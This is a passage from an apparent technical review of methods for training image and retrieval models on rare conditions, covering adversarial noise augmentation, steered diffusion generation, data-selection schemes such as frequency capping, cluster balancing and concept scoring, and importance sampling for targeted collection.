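A model can already handle many random edits. A training procedure can instead search for edits that cause mistakes, as adversarial noise training does. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) began with plain Gaussian noise, adding it to half the images in each batch. At a well-chosen strength, the noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. The benchmark includes Gaussian noise, but accuracy on the 12 corruption types other than noise also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

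They then replaced the Gaussian noise with the output of a small neural network, the generator. The generator learns to produce noise of a fixed total strength that increases the classifier's loss as much as possible, while the classifier learns to withstand it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. They occasionally train a new generator from scratch, in case the old one is stuck producing less effective noise.

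The version that can produce small correlated patterns, somewhat like snow, scored 50.4% overall, the figure quoted in the 2021 review. On the 12 corruption types other than noise, it scored 47.0%, about the same as training with plain Gaussian noise. AugMix scored 48.3% overall and 50.4% on those 12. The search therefore helped mainly against noise, while AugMix's varied edits worked better on the other corruptions.

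Whether adversarial training helps also depends on how it limits changes to the image. Rusak and colleagues found that standard adversarial training, which limits how much each pixel can change, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 29.1%. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports improvements on every corruption type when the limit applies to the total change to the image.

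AugMax combines random variety with a search for difficulty. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept AugMix's random operations but chose the mixing weights to make the classifier's loss as large as possible:

$$m^*, w^* = \arg\max_{m,\,w}\; L\big(f(g(x;\, m, w)),\, y\big).$$

Here $g$ mixes the altered copies with the original and $f$ is the classifier. The method starts from random mixing weights and adjusts them in five or ten small steps that each increase the loss. The classifier then trains on the original and the hard mixture, with a consistency penalty like AugMix's.

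AugMax raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.9 to 3.0 points over AugMix, depending on the network, but by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C. Part of the improvement comes from a new normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals. With one network, AugMix scored 89.0% on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with the new layer 89.7% and AugMax with the layer 90.7%.

Making examples harder without keeping them varied reduced accuracy. In a variant where the search chose the strength of each operation as well as the mixing weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell to 38.7%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training and 62.7% for AugMix. A programme that made only the hardest foggy images it could find might fail in the same way.

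These methods also slow training. On ImageNet, a pass through the data took 1.4 times as long as usual with AugMix, twice as long with AugMax and 14 times as long with standard adversarial training. *Data-Efficient Augmentation for Training Neural Networks* (Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) gives a higher figure for AugMix, three times or more, because it adds extra copies of each image.

Augmenting only selected images can reduce computation. One CIFAR-10 experiment applied a computationally intensive method to a selected 30% of the images while training on all of them. This was 3.4 times faster than augmenting every image and kept three-quarters of the accuracy gain. *VTruST* (Das, Nag and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats an augmented dataset as partly redundant and selects a subset of it. A team may still have to choose among examples even when making them takes almost no effort.

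AugMix and AugMax date from a period when researchers compared networks trained from scratch on fairly small datasets. Larger models pretrained on far more data have since reached much lower error on ImageNet-C. Meanwhile, some researchers have moved from editing photographs to generating new images.

### Generating images that the model finds difficult

Editing can change only what a photograph already shows, but a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small steps, can produce a new scene from a text description. The description also serves as the label. But most generated images resemble ones the classifier already handles, so adding more brings diminishing gains.

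One remedy is to generate a huge pool and keep only the difficult images. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, instead steer the diffusion model towards difficult images while it is making them. They measure difficulty by the entropy of the classifier's prediction,

$$H(f(x)) = -\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x),$$

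where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$. An image that it considers equally likely to show a stop sign or a yield sign has an entropy of 0.69. One that it labels "stop" with 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.06.

If $p(x)$ is the probability that the diffusion model would normally produce an image, the steered model approximately samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\omega H(f(x))}.$$

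The exponential factor is proportional to an importance weight, which is the ratio of an image's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives ordinary generation, and larger values favour images the classifier is less certain about. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, runs the classifier on that estimate and adjusts the image slightly in the direction that increases the prediction's entropy.

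Training begins with ordinary generated images. Whenever accuracy on real photographs stops improving, the diffusion model generates a new batch aimed at what the classifier is currently uncertain about. For the class "school bus", early batches contained odd colours and grey tones, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Images that the classifier got wrong when they were added had often been easier for it earlier in training, so a fixed list of hard examples would go out of date as training continued.

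On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 640,000 steered images gave better accuracy than 13 million ordinary generated ones. On a subset of 100 classes, 400,000 steered images matched three million ordinary ones. A steered image takes 1.8 times as long to make, but generating a large pool and discarding most of it took about five times as much compute as steering for similar accuracy. Too much steering reduced accuracy, probably because the most uncertain images include misleading outliers.

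The method trains the classifier without real images but still relies on them elsewhere. On ImageNet, it uses 50,000 labelled photographs to decide when to generate more training images, and the diffusion model was trained on real pictures. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best classifier trained this way scored 55.1%, compared with 82.6% for one trained on real images, but it scored higher than that classifier on sketches and artistic renditions.

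Uncertainty also differs from rarity. Sampling by entropy favours foggy images if the classifier is uncertain about them, regardless of how often fog occurs on the road or how much harm a mistake would do. If the classifier confidently misreads a foggy sign, the image has low entropy, so the method would tend not to select it.

### Simulators, world models and mixed generators

A driving simulator offers more control than a diffusion model because it computes the image from an explicit description of the scene. The team can set the weather and let the traffic and camera respond, which is much closer to a soft intervention than editing a photograph is. The labels are exact because the software placed every object. But headlights come on in the fog only if a programmer has written a rule for them, and the images may differ from a real camera's in other ways.

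A driving world model is a network trained on recorded drives to predict future video frames from past ones and the car's actions. Some versions also accept a description of the weather. In principle, such a model could learn that cars in fog slow down and use their lights, but it needs footage of fog to do so. It can therefore generate new combinations of conditions it has seen more easily than conditions missing from its training data.

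Images from one generator may also share features, such as a characteristic texture, that a model may learn to rely on. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) therefore used four image generators to train a CLIP-style model entirely on synthetic images and captions. Two were older versions of Stable Diffusion, which produce varied but less accurate images. The other two, SDXL-Turbo and SANA, follow captions more closely but with less variety.

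Each dataset had 500,000 images, so making four images per caption meant using a quarter as many captions. Combining several generators with four images per caption improved the average score across several tests by 19.0% relative to a baseline with one generator and one image per caption. Four images per caption from a single generator improved it by 14.1%, so most of the gain came from showing each caption several times, and less came from using different generators. The comparison was only among synthetic datasets, and accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes from their names rose only from 8.2% to 9.9%.

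PolyGen also tried to control what changed between images. One language model wrote a caption, and another changed a single aspect of it, such as the lighting, background or viewpoint. Training on these pairs, with images from three generators, improved results by an average of 9.1% on two tests of fine distinctions between captions.

This resembles a soft intervention written in words, but both steps can go wrong. Other language models correctly identified which aspect had changed in 74% of the pairs. The image generators also often failed to show small differences between captions. For a rare condition, this could produce an image labelled "stop sign in dense fog" with hardly any fog in it. Brusini and colleagues reduced the harm by dropping the comparisons that relied most on these unreliable images.

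### Filtering synthetic questions about rare names

Synthetic examples of rare cases are also useful in language, where a fact can supply both a question and its answer. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about little-known people, places and works. They started with Contriever, an existing retriever that represents questions and Wikipedia passages as vectors. It finds the passages closest to a question, which then go to a language model. Contriever tends to confuse rare names that look alike, such as Pope John XIX and Patriarch John X, so they trained it further to tell such names apart.

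Zhang and colleagues took facts about rarely viewed subjects from the database Wikidata and turned them into about 86,000 questions with known answers. They then used a second network to reconstruct each question from its vector. If the reconstruction was accurate, they treated the question as easy to learn and kept it, which left about 22,000. On the benchmark PopQA, they measured how often the ten retrieved passages included the answer:

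| Additional training data | Rare names | Frequent names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| 22,000 random questions about rare names | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| All 86,000 questions | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 22,000 filtered questions | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Random questions about rare names accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in retrieval, and filtering added the rest. Filtering mattered more for the final answers. With the language model LLaMA-3 8B, accuracy on rare names rose from 23.7% to 25.2% with random questions and to 29.8% with filtered ones. According to the paper's appendix, random selection brought no improvement, but the paper's figures show a small one. Using all 86,000 questions made retrieval worse for frequent names, so adding more rare examples can hurt performance on common ones.

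RPDR keeps easy examples, while deliberate practice selects difficult ones. The two results are compatible because a question can be new to a system and still be easy for it to learn. Deliberate practice also lost accuracy when it selected too strongly for uncertainty. In both cases, the useful examples seem to be those that the model gets wrong but can learn.

Such a filter leaves some rare cases uncovered. Names with unusual spellings or characters often failed the reconstruction test, so the filtered data contained few of them. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of the system's remaining failures and found that 72% involved such names. They trained a classifier to send some questions to an ordinary keyword search instead, which raised retrieval for rare names from 74.5% to 79.1%.

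## The case for selecting training examples from a large pool

A larger dataset adds clear images along with foggy ones, and adding artificial fog to a clear image leaves the traffic as it was on a clear day. Advocates of data selection would instead look for real fog in a pool, a large collection of candidate images from which a team draws its training set. If fog affects one image in 10,000, a pool of 100 million images contains about 10,000 foggy ones. A random sample of one million would include about 100 of them. A team that could recognise the foggy images could include all 10,000 in a training set of the same size, which would make fog a hundred times as common there as in the pool.

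However, nobody has labelled the pool by weather, so the team needs another way to find out what the images show. It can read their captions, group similar images together or detect the elements in each image. If the pool has no images of a particular condition, none of these methods can supply them.

### Capping common concepts

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 terms and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term, but did not release the data. Xu, Xie and colleagues reconstructed the procedure in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023). Their terms include every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with word pairs, article titles and entries from the dictionary WordNet. They matched these terms to the captions of 1.6 billion images from the web.

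The matches were unevenly distributed across the terms. Only 3.2% of the terms had more than 20,000 matches, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The word "photo" alone had 54 million matches, and 114,000 terms had none.

Frequency capping reduces this imbalance by keeping an example of a concept with probability

$$P(\text{keep}) = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{\text{count}}\right),$$

where the count is the number of examples of the concept in the pool and $t$ is the cap. With $t = 20{,}000$, capping cuts a concept with two million images to 1% of them, or 20,000, and keeps all the images of a concept that has only 500. The ratio between the two falls from 4,000 to 40.

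A caption matches 3.5 terms on average. Each matched term gets its own random draw, and the pair stays in the dataset if any draw succeeds. A caption with a rare term therefore always stays, along with the common words in it.

Capping terms one at a time does not protect rare combinations of common terms, the kind that worried Drenkow and colleagues. Suppose, as an invented example, that "fog" and "stop sign" each have two million matches, and that 500 captions contain both and no other term. Each of these captions has two 1% chances of being kept, so only about ten of the 500 would remain.

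Capping improved results on standard tests. Xu and colleagues trained the same model on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, drawn from either the whole matched pool or a capped set of 400 million. The capped set left out three-quarters of the pool but raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 65.5% and the average over 26 tests from 56.6% to 58.2%. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave slightly lower averages.

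Selection also works better with a larger pool. When Xu and colleagues applied the same cap to a pool of 10.7 billion pairs, they got a billion training pairs, and the additional ones came from less common terms. A larger model's average rose from 67.1% to 70.2%. Raising the cap to 170,000 gave 2.5 billion pairs but a similar average of 69.8%.

The gains came with lower accuracy on some popular subjects. In the comparison with the whole pool, accuracy on bird species rose from 50.8% to 63.4%, but accuracy on car models fell from 77.0% to 70.7% and on German traffic signs from 41.4% to 35.8%. A subject can be common on the web and still need many examples, so a car manufacturer would have reason to raise the cap for some terms.

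Captions are also a poor guide to image corruptions. A photographer may mention fog but seldom mentions sensor noise or JPEG compression, so counting terms in captions is an unreliable way to estimate how many noisy or compressed images a pool contains.

### Balanced sampling from clusters

Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, select data without captions or labels. A trained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into $k$ clusters, each centered on the average of its members, called the centroid.

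K-means puts most of its centroids where images are most plentiful, so a popular subject takes up many clusters and remains overrepresented even if the same number of images is taken from each cluster. *Balancing Web Data Distributions*, a summary of the method, explains that the centroids are still spread a little more evenly than the images. Running k-means again on the centroids produces new ones that are spread more evenly still, and several rounds produce a hierarchy of clusters.

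Mathematical theory gives an idea of the effect. When $k$ is large, the density of centroids is roughly proportional to

$$p^{\,d/(d+2)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the images and $d$ the number of dimensions. In two dimensions this is a square root. A region with 10,000 times the density of another gets 100 times the density of centroids after one round, ten times after two and about three times after three. Embeddings have many more dimensions, so each round does less. The full method therefore also repeats the clustering within each level, using resampled data.

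*Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) groups 3.2 million images of ice crystals into 50,000 clusters, which it then groups into 5,000 larger clusters, then 1,000, and finally 200. To choose a sample, the algorithm divides the desired number of images among the 200 top-level clusters, then divides each cluster's share among the clusters inside it, and so on down the hierarchy.

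Small clusters may have fewer images than an equal share. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sound recordings, handles this by choosing the whole number $n$ that minimises

$$\left|\,N - \sum_j \min(n, s_j)\right|,$$

where $N$ is the desired total and $s_j$ the size of cluster $j$. Suppose that three clusters have 900, 90 and 10 images and the team wants 150. The solution is $n = 70$, which takes 70 images from each of the larger clusters and all ten from the smallest.

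Vo and colleagues tested the method on a pool of 743 million web images, and also on satellite images and text. In all three, features learned from the selected data were better than those learned from unselected data, and at least as good as those learned from datasets curated by hand.

The balance gets worse as the sample grows. If the team in the example wants 500 images, it has to take 400 from the largest cluster, because the others contain only 100 in total. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, 2025) found this effect in tissue images, where the smallest clusters ran out so early that every selected set larger than 1% of the data was significantly imbalanced.

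Chen also found that balancing one level of the hierarchy left the other level examined almost as imbalanced as possible. The densest large clusters contained more of the small ones, so giving each small cluster an equal share of the examples gave the large clusters unequal shares. A team that balanced its data by type of road scene might therefore still have very unequal amounts of each kind of weather.

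### Drawing a new sample in each epoch

A fixed selection permanently discards the images it leaves out. *DynamiCS*, a method from Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, draws a new sample in every epoch, or pass through the training data. The number of images it takes from cluster $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T,$$

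where $c_i$ is the cluster's size, $T$ the total for the epoch and $\alpha$ a setting that controls the balance. If $\alpha$ is 1, the shares match the pool, and if it is 0, every cluster gets an equal share. Liang and colleagues use 0.2, which reduces the ratio between clusters of one million and 1,000 images from 1,000 to about four. A small cluster can receive a share larger than its size, in which case the sampler repeats some of its images.

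Liang and colleagues trained models in four ways on half of a dataset of 130 million image-text pairs to separate the effect of rebalancing from that of redrawing. They tested the models on ImageNet and on *Let It Wag!*, a set of 290 categories that are rare in web training data.

| Half used for training | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random, redrawn each epoch | 66.2% | 36.2% |
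| Rebalanced by cluster, fixed | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| Rebalanced by cluster, redrawn each epoch | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Most of the improvement on rare categories came from rebalancing. Redrawing the sample added 0.7 points when it was random and 2.8 points when it was rebalanced, perhaps because a fixed rebalanced sample discards much of each large cluster.

Liang and colleagues argue against making the shares completely equal, but their evidence is weak. In a smaller experiment, accuracy on the rare categories was 20.2% with $\alpha = 0.2$, 19.5% with equal shares ($\alpha = 0$) and 13.4% with random sampling. Reducing the imbalance clearly helped, but $\alpha = 0.2$ was only 0.7 percentage points better than equal shares.

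The method also outperformed sampling all 130 million pairs equally for the same total number of training examples. Accuracy was 50.2% versus 42.4% on the rare categories, and 71.3% versus 68.7% on ImageNet. The rebalanced model trained for about 20 epochs and drew a new sample for each, so it saw more images than a single sample contains. For example, a cluster that supplies a tenth of its images each epoch will have supplied about 88% of them after 20 epochs. The result is therefore better evidence for changing how often a model sees each image than for discarding images.

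Accuracy on popular subjects fell again. Compared with sampling all the pairs equally, accuracy on bird species rose from 58.1% to 70.8%, but accuracy on car models fell from 86.6% to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern using captions instead of clusters, which suggests that rebalancing itself causes the loss.

Other methods also adjust the balance during training. Xu and colleagues applied their cap while loading the data, which let the model see more of the common examples over time. The average score over 26 tests rose from 58.2% to 58.5%. In *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining*, Ghosh (2026) selects each training batch for the diversity of its concepts and reports the clearest gains on tests of rare categories.

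### Counting the concepts in each image

Clustering puts each image in a single group, although one photograph may show a bird, a branch, a feeder and somebody's hand. The encoder may group it with other birds of the same species, and the sampler then doesn't account for the hand. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) separately counts each concept in an image, meaning any recurring element of the data, including objects, attributes, textures and backgrounds.

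They find the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an encoder's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder, DINOv3, divides an image into patches and computes a vector $v$ for each. The autoencoder then calculates

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,v + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $z$ has 16,384 entries, one per feature, and $\phi$ sets all but the 32 largest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ as close as possible to $v$. Because so few features can be nonzero for each patch, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a beak or the edge of a sign, without anyone specifying them in advance. The activation $x_i[c]$ of concept $c$ in image $i$ is its highest value across the image's patches.

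Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Matched Data, Better Models*, use a sparse autoencoder to make the training set resemble a target dataset. They measure how often each feature occurs in the target, then select images from the pool that together have a similar distribution. On one benchmark of web data, their method came within 1% of the best results with less than a fifth of the leading method's computing time. A team with a few hundred photographs of foggy roads could use them as the target. Conditions missing from the target will tend to be scarce in the selection too, so the target must already contain the right mix.

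Zhang and colleagues need no target. They define a concept's support as the sum of its activations in the selected images and score a selection $S$ by

$$F(S) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\right).$$

Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of support for a concept adds less to the score than the one before. If a concept has support $s$, one more unit adds $\log\frac{2+s}{1+s}$. This gain is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for a concept that the selection does not yet include and $\log(101/100) \approx 0.010$ for one with a support of 99. An image with a new concept can therefore add about 70 times as much to the score as one that repeats a familiar concept, and nobody has to set a cutoff for which concepts count as rare.

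Checking every possible selection would take far too long, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the image that increases the score $F$ most. Adding an image never lowers $F$, and an image adds no more to a large selection than to a smaller one within it. For functions with these properties, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. This guarantee does not cover the accuracy of a model trained on the selection.

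These properties also save computation. An image's gain can only shrink as the selection grows, so the algorithm can skip any image whose previous gain is too low. It recalculates about 50 gains for each image it selects. Ranking a pool of 12 million images took about 1.3 hours on one machine without a graphics processor.

This score would still favour a strange image that resembles nothing else in the pool. Zhang and colleagues therefore add support from neighbouring images, and replace $x_i[c]$ in the score with

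$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_{t:\, i \in N(t)} a_{ti}\,x_t[c].$$

$N(t)$ contains the three images whose concepts are most similar to those of image $t$, and the weights $a_{ti}$ divide the contribution of image $t$ among them according to similarity. An image gains from this term when it is among the nearest neighbours of other images. $\beta$ is 0.05 in most of the tests described here.

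### Results with a tenth of the data

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection and at least nine other methods. They tested it on North American birds (NABirds), car models (Stanford Cars), and two datasets in which the background is a misleading clue, Waterbirds and Spawrious. In the Waterbirds training set, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. The results for a tenth of the data are averages over three runs.

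| Test | Random choice | Best other method | *Mind the Tail* | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, accuracy | 35.6% | 39.7% | 42.9% | 80.3% |
| Stanford Cars, accuracy | 21.9% | 26.0% | 23.9% | 87.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 52.3% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, worst-group accuracy | 63.8% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% |

The distribution matching method of Das and colleagues reached 61.0% on Waterbirds. The diminishing returns from the logarithm matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a plain sum, accuracy fell to 37.8% on NABirds and 50.6% on Waterbirds.

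Training on all the data was far better for recognising birds and cars. The models trained for the same number of steps regardless of selection size, so the smaller sets did not save training time in these experiments. With half the data, the method reached 75.2% on NABirds and 79.3% on Waterbirds, slightly below the results with the full datasets. The method is therefore useful mainly when a team cannot store, label or process all its data.

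Results on broader datasets were mixed. A CLIP model trained on a selected tenth of a collection of 12 million captioned images scored 6.4% on ImageNet, compared with 3.6% after random selection and 32.4% with the full collection. A classifier trained on a selected tenth of ImageNet scored 49.2%, slightly above random selection (48.6%) but below the best other method (50.1%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that a random sample of ImageNet may already include most of what a standard classifier needs.

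Most of the other methods changed the training images without changing the mix of concepts much. A random tenth of NABirds contained 7,973 of the autoencoder's concepts, and the other methods' selections contained between 7,449 and 8,215. Zhang and colleagues' selection contained 8,951. It also shifted support towards rare concepts, reducing the support-weighted average prevalence of its concepts to 74% of the full dataset's.

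One of these rare concepts, a human hand, was active in only 160 of the 23,929 training images in NABirds. Those 160 images showed birds from 108 categories. Random selection kept 20 of them, from 20 categories, while the new method kept 60, from 50 categories. On test images with a prominent hand, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 51.4%, a gain of 22.8 points, compared with 7.3 points overall.

A hand in a photograph does not help identify a bird, just as fog does not help identify a street sign. If a training set shows hands with only a few species, a model may associate hands with those species, or perform badly because hands are unfamiliar. The percentages match 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35, so the test may have been very small. But the result fits a broader comparison, in which accuracy improved most on images with concepts whose support had increased.

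In the Waterbirds experiment, only 4.0% of the randomly selected images had a bird against the unexpected background, compared with 18.8% of those chosen by the new method. To control for this difference, Zhang and colleagues also made random selections that matched the new method's number of images for each combination of bird and background. These raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, about 70% of the method's total gain. The remaining 4.9 points came from which images the method chose within each combination.

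Those last points are uncertain, because when Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on Waterbirds instead of ImageNet, worst-group accuracy at the same budget was 63.4%, no better than the matched random selection. A team that already knows the background of every image could therefore get most of the benefit by balancing the combinations directly. The method's advantage is that it found many of the unusual combinations without information about which backgrounds mattered.

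### Rare examples and noisy ones

A search for unusual images will also find mistakes. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) distinguish atypical examples, which are unusual but correct, from noisy ones, which have a corrupted image or label. A stop sign half-covered in snow is atypical, and a yield sign labelled "stop" is noisy. More pictures of snowy signs would help a model recognise them, whereas more mislabelled signs would only make it less accurate. Yet a model may give the label a low probability in both cases.

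D'souza and colleagues tested whether the model's response to additional data could separate atypical examples from noisy ones. They altered two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so that 60% of the examples were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% were noisy, with randomly shuffled labels. During ordinary training, the probabilities for atypical and noisy examples came to overlap so much that ranking could not separate the two groups.

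They then generated the additional data by augmentation. They randomly cropped and flipped every image for three epochs, then only the 20% of images whose labels had the lowest probabilities under the model. The probabilities for atypical examples rose, while those for noisy ones stayed among the lowest. A team could use this difference to decide which difficult images to collect more of and which to check for errors.

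The same procedure did not always produce the best classifier. When the atypical examples were simply less frequent, augmenting only difficult images gave 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% for augmenting everything. On CIFAR-100, augmenting everything did better, with 54.3% compared with 48.8%. The labeling errors were also random, which may make them easier to detect than a person's consistent confusion of two similar signs.

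Methods that select images a model finds difficult did badly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. When selecting a tenth of NABirds, a method based on the size of a model's errors scored 16.8% and one based on how often a model forgets an answer scored 22.4%, both well below random selection. Noise may only partly explain this, because a model with very little data also needs some ordinary examples.

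Selecting by rarity alone was harmful too. Zhang and colleagues scored each image by adding up $1/\rho_c$ for its active concepts, where $\rho_c$ is the fraction of images in which concept $c$ occurs. The selected images had 8.2 times as much support for tail concepts, but accuracy on NABirds was lower than with random choice:

| How the tenth was selected | NABirds accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rarity alone | 33.1% |
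| Random choice | 35.6% |
| Concept score without neighbour support | 37.9% |
| Full method | 42.9% |

Neighbour support accounts for five of the 7.3 points by which the full method beat random choice. Several similar images suggest that an unusual feature is a real, recurring condition, while an image without close neighbours may be an accident. The benefit shrinks as the selection grows and was only 0.2 points with half the data.

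Neighbour support does not protect against wrong labels, however, because the method compares images without using their labels. A clear photograph of a yield sign has many close neighbours even if it is labelled "stop". A team would still need people to check the labels, or something like the training test of D'souza and colleagues.

Neighbour support also puts genuine one-off examples at a disadvantage. Feldman's theory implies that some of these are worth memorising, because similar cases will turn up later. The best weight for neighbours, $\beta$, accordingly varied between datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with varied subjects, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2 with a tenth of the data increased accuracy from 12.0% to 23.5%. On NABirds, 0.05 worked better than 2, and on Spawrious, again with a tenth of the data, the method did slightly better without neighbours. Zhang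 and colleagues used results like these to choose $\beta$ for each type of dataset, which may make the method look somewhat better than it would on an untried dataset.

### Concepts that the encoder misses

Selecting examples by cluster or concept depends on an encoder, which may have been trained on few examples of the rarest conditions. If the encoder gives foggy and clear photographs nearly the same embedding, clustering will not separate them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the encoder represents concepts well. They support this assumption by inspecting examples from the clusters, but this is unlikely to reveal a concept that has no cluster.

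Zhang and colleagues repeated their selection with five encoders, including versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. Averaged over several budgets, accuracy on NABirds ranged only from 60.8% to 62.0%, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.1% to 76.8%, so the method doesn't depend on a particular encoder. But encoders trained on similar web images could all miss the same rare conditions, and average accuracy would barely show it.

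The autoencoder can also lose detail, because it learned by minimising the average reconstruction error over 100 million image patches. A pattern found in one patch in ten million would appear about ten times and barely affect that average. The version that Zhang and colleagues used left about 26% of the variation in the encoder's output unexplained, and 472 of its 16,384 features were rarely or never active. The unexplained variation could include random detail and rare concepts.

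A longer list of concepts may not solve the problem. In the supplement to the work on batches, Ghosh examined a network that tags the objects in an image. When its vocabulary grew from 4,029 to 19,261 terms, it overestimated how many objects were present, partly because many of the new categories, such as species of snake, look alike. A sampler that relied on these tags might overcount its examples of a rare species and stop selecting more.

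One remedy is to improve the encoder along with the selection. *Scalable Data Balancing for Unlabeled Satellite Imagery* (2021) trains an encoder on the unbalanced data, takes an equal number of images from each of its clusters, trains a new encoder on those and repeats the process. On one unbalanced dataset, this gave 90% accuracy, compared with 40% for a baseline with 2.5 times as many training images. The process can sharpen a distinction that the first encoder makes poorly, but if that encoder mixes foggy images completely with clear ones, equal sampling will not make fog any more common in the next round.

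Corrupted images may be especially hard to find this way. Encoders in the DINO family learn partly by producing similar embeddings for cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of the same image. This helps them recognise a stop sign in a blurred photograph, but it may also remove the information a sampler needs to find blurred photographs.

A car manufacturer can use camera metadata and local weather records instead of an encoder, as in graph-guided sampling. It could cap the frequency of categories such as "visibility below 50 metres" or "high sensitivity at night". It could also use the records to check whether an encoder separates foggy images from clear ones before relying on the encoder's clusters.

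## The case for seeking out rare events when data is collected

Suppose one road image in a billion shows fog dense enough to hide the lettering on a nearby stop sign. A pool of 100 million images then has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Caps, clusters and concept scores change how often a model trains on the images in a pool, but they can't add images that are missing from it. Advocates of targeted collection would change what data is collected. A team could send cars out when fog is forecast, save footage whenever a car brakes hard, or simulate the conditions it wants.

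A team's ability to seek out rare events depends on how much control it has over the inputs. Engineers who study waves with a numerical solver can compute the result for any wave they choose. *Operator Learning* (2025), a review of neural networks that imitate such solvers, treats this freedom as a reason to let the learning algorithm choose its own examples. *On the Benefits of Active Data Collection in Operator Learning* (2024) proves that, for a class of linear problems, choosing the inputs can make the error fall arbitrarily fast as the number of examples grows. A car company can choose routes and hours but can't control when a cyclist falls, so it mostly records ordinary driving on a huge scale and uses automatic rules, or triggers, to pick out the few seconds worth keeping.

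### Importance sampling

A dataset built this way contains far more fog than the road does. Importance sampling corrects for the difference with weights. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of an example and $q(x)$ its probability under the team's sampling plan. For any quantity $f(x)$, such as a model's loss on the example,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)] = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q[w(x)\,f(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

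The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. A weighted average over the team's data has the same expected value as a plain average over natural data. The plan must give some probability to every case that matters, because weighting can't correct for cases that are never sampled.

A team might sample an event with a natural probability of 0.0001 at a rate of 0.1, without changing the mix of cases within it.

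| Expected in 10,000 draws | Natural sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | 1 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each rare case | 1 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary cases | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Weight of each ordinary case | 1 | 1.111 |

The weighted total for the rare cases is 1 in both columns, but in the targeted sample it comes from 1,000 cases. If a model fails on half of the rare cases, one natural example in 20,000 is a rare case that it gets wrong. In 10,000 natural draws, a tester has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 141% of the true value. The targeted sample contains about 500 failures, which reduces the standard error to 4.4%. Natural sampling would need about ten million draws to match that. The only loss of precision is on ordinary cases, because the targeted sample contains slightly fewer of them.

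A tester who wants to know how often a system fails has to keep the weights. In training, a team can keep them or drop them, and the choice changes what the model learns to do:

$$L_{\text{kept}} = 0.0001\,L_{\text{rare}} + 0.9999\,L_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad L_{\text{dropped}} = 0.1\,L_{\text{rare}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

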